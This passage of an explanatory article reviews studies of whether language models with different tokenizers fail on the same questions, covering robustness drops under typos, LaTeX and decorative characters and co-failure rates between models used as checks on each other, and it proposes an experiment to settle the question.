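Models of one family usually have the same tokenizer, so these two figures overlap. Vera Zúñiga says that the data do not fully separate family from tokenizer and can't rule out that the tokenizer contributes something. An earlier comparison of 12 models shows that a shared vocabulary is not enough to make models alike. Eleven of the models used one of two vocabularies. Pythia-410M agreed with a version of itself trained on deduplicated text on 64% of the strings, but with the models from three other families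 on only 34% to 39%.

The study is also only distantly related to shared mistakes. A token repeated twice has no correct continuation, so two models that continue it the same way have not made the same error. The comparison across all 19 models also left out words that tokenizers split differently, where the tokenizer probably matters most, because it used only strings that are a single token in every model.

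### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues came much closer to isolating the tokenizer's effect. They trained 14 models, each with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables, on the same mix of text in five languages. The models had the same design, and any token that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embedding. The tokenizers came from existing models such as GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. One, from ByT5, splits text into single bytes.

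They asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with changes that alter the tokens but not the meaning, such as typos, missing accents, decorative characters and LaTeX (a notation for formulas). They measured the drop as the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 0.20.

Average drops ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, with 13 of the 14 tokenizers between 0.22 and 0.27. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version three times from different random starting points, the drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of the spread among those 13. The researchers report that most differences between tokenizers are statistically significant, but their test compares answers from one training run per tokenizer, so it can't rule out such chance differences.

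The tokenizer TokenMonster is the exception, at 0.17. It tends to split a word the same way with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. The model using it also did worse on the unchanged questions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

Differences in the amount of training text also complicate the comparison. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but that was about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text, the range of their drops narrowed from 0.22–0.26 to 0.23–0.25.

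### Errors on single questions

Average drops don't show whether two models failed on the same questions, which is what matters for a check, but results on a few individual questions give some idea. All 14 models recognized m^3 as a unit of volume in plain text, but only 8 did when it was written between dollar signs, as in LaTeX (`$m^3$`), and only 2 did when the 3 was also in braces (`$m^{3}$`).

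With braces, 12 of the 14 models failed, so each model that failed did so along with 11 of the other 13. That is a co-failure rate of 85% on this question, even though all 14 models have different tokenizers. With dollar signs alone, 6 models failed, and the rate was 5 out of 13, or 38%. One question can't establish a general rate, but it shows that an unusual format can make models with different tokenizers fail together.

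The two models that answered correctly when the expression had braces used the TokenMonster and Qwen 3 tokenizers. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the expression into the same four pieces as Qwen 3's (`$m`, `^{`, `3` and `}$`), but the model using it answered incorrectly, so the split can't explain the difference between these two models. Qwen 3's tokenizer may have helped its model learn the notation better during training, or the two results may differ only by chance, as they might between two runs with the same tokenizer.

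A question about methane had a similar result. Every model recognized the formula CH4, but only the versions with the Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 tokenizers recognized a diagram of the molecule made of letters, dashes and vertical lines. The version with GPT-4o's tokenizer failed even though that tokenizer kept the middle row, H-C-H, in one piece.

Tokenizers differ most clearly on decorative characters, such as circled or script letters, which look like ordinary letters but have different codes. Thirteen models had drops of 0.51 to 0.61. The model with the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, had a drop of only 0.11 because that tokenizer converts most such characters to plain letters before splitting the text. A checker with this tokenizer should catch many errors that the other models share. But a developer could avoid these errors without a checker by running the same conversion before any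 other model.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 14 models on a wider range of benchmarks. Their average scores differed by 4.5 percentage points. On the ANALOGICAL benchmark, scores ranged from 36% to 82%, so on at least 46% of the questions the highest-scoring model was right and the lowest-scoring model was wrong.

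Two models with a gap like this may still be poor checks on each other. The weaker model may fail on every question that the stronger one misses, as well as many others. The co-failure rate for the stronger model's errors would then be 100%, and the weaker model would never correct it. Total parameter counts also ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion because vocabulary sizes differed, so some of the gap may not come from how the tokenizers split text.

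A developer also can't yet choose a useful combination of tokenizers from their measurable properties. Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 of these properties, including the average number of tokens per word, with the performance of 159 models. None predicted performance reliably across languages, tasks and groups of models. Scores on letter tasks were only weakly related to general performance, except on one 40-item test in Farsi. Progress on letter tasks is therefore weak evidence about a model's other errors, or about whether other models share them.

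### Stronger models and direct answers

Different tokenizers may still make models fail on different questions, because reasoning doesn't change the tokenizer, and models from 2025 still made errors in long additions that matched the size of their tokens. Many products also give quick answers with little reasoning. A tokenizer also affects how a model learns from all its training text, so it could influence errors unrelated to letters or digits. The large differences that Lopardo and colleagues found on some benchmarks fit this idea, although they don't show that each model correctly answers questions that others miss.

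Altıntaş and colleagues also report that model size made little difference. With Llama's tokenizer, the drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than the number of parameters or the length of training.

Altıntaş and colleagues' own results for commercially trained models weaken the part about training. The model they trained with Qwen 3's tokenizer had a drop of 0.26. Qwen's own base models, which have the same tokenizer and far more training, had drops of 0.11 to 0.17. The smallest has only 0.6 billion parameters, so size can't explain the smaller drops. The average drop on LaTeX was 0.09 across 20 outside models, compared with 0.22 for the researchers' own 14 models. On decorative characters, the outside models still had a large drop of 0.46, compared with 0.53 for the 14 models. The researchers warn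 that these groups differ in many ways, but more training seems to help a model handle unusual splits if the format is common enough in its training text.

Reasoning could further reduce the differences in which questions models fail on. Once a model has spelled out "cranberry", it works from single letters, as a model with any other tokenizer would, so its tokenizer has little effect on the counting. If two reasoning models spell the word correctly and then miscount, their tokenizers are probably not the cause.

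On this view, different tokenizers make models fail on different questions mainly when the models are weaker or answer without reasoning first. This seems the more likely account for questions about ordinary words, which reasoning models can easily recall how to spell. It is less certain for long numbers and rare strings, which are harder to copy and spell out. The controlled experiments can't settle this, because they used small base models that answered multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought.

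### An experiment that would decide

To find out, researchers would need to compare pairs of models that use different tokenizers with pairs that use the same one. Any two training runs lead to somewhat different errors, so a co-failure rate of 60% between models with different tokenizers doesn't by itself show that the tokenizers had an effect. If two runs with the same tokenizer also had a rate of 60%, the different tokenizers would have had no effect on the rate, but if those runs had a rate of 75%, the tokenizers would account for the 15-point difference.

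The researchers would train several models with each of a few tokenizers, using the same text but different random starting points. The models should be large enough to benefit from reasoning and should all receive the same reasoning training. Each model would answer the same letter questions, long additions and general questions, once directly and once with a chain of thought. The models should also have similar accuracy, because a more accurate model has a lower co-failure rate as a checker whatever its tokenizer.

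| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Pairs with different tokenizers share fewer errors, with and without reasoning | Different tokenizers still make a second model a better check |
| They share fewer errors only in direct answers | The benefit is limited to fast or cheap systems |
| They share as many errors as pairs with the same tokenizer | The variety comes from other differences between models |

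Researchers should report error agreement as well as the co-failure rate, because a tokenizer could change a model's wrong answers without changing which questions it gets wrong. This is likely in addition, where two models may fail on the same problem but one gets three digits wrong and the other gets one digit wrong.

Part of this could be done without training new models. Altıntaş and colleagues have already trained 14 models with different tokenizers, plus two extra runs of the one with Llama's tokenizer. The answers of these 16 models to the altered questions would give 117 pairs with different tokenizers and 3 pairs with the same one. Three pairs from a single tokenizer are too few for a firm conclusion, but a large difference between the two groups would be visible. Reasoning models would require new training runs.
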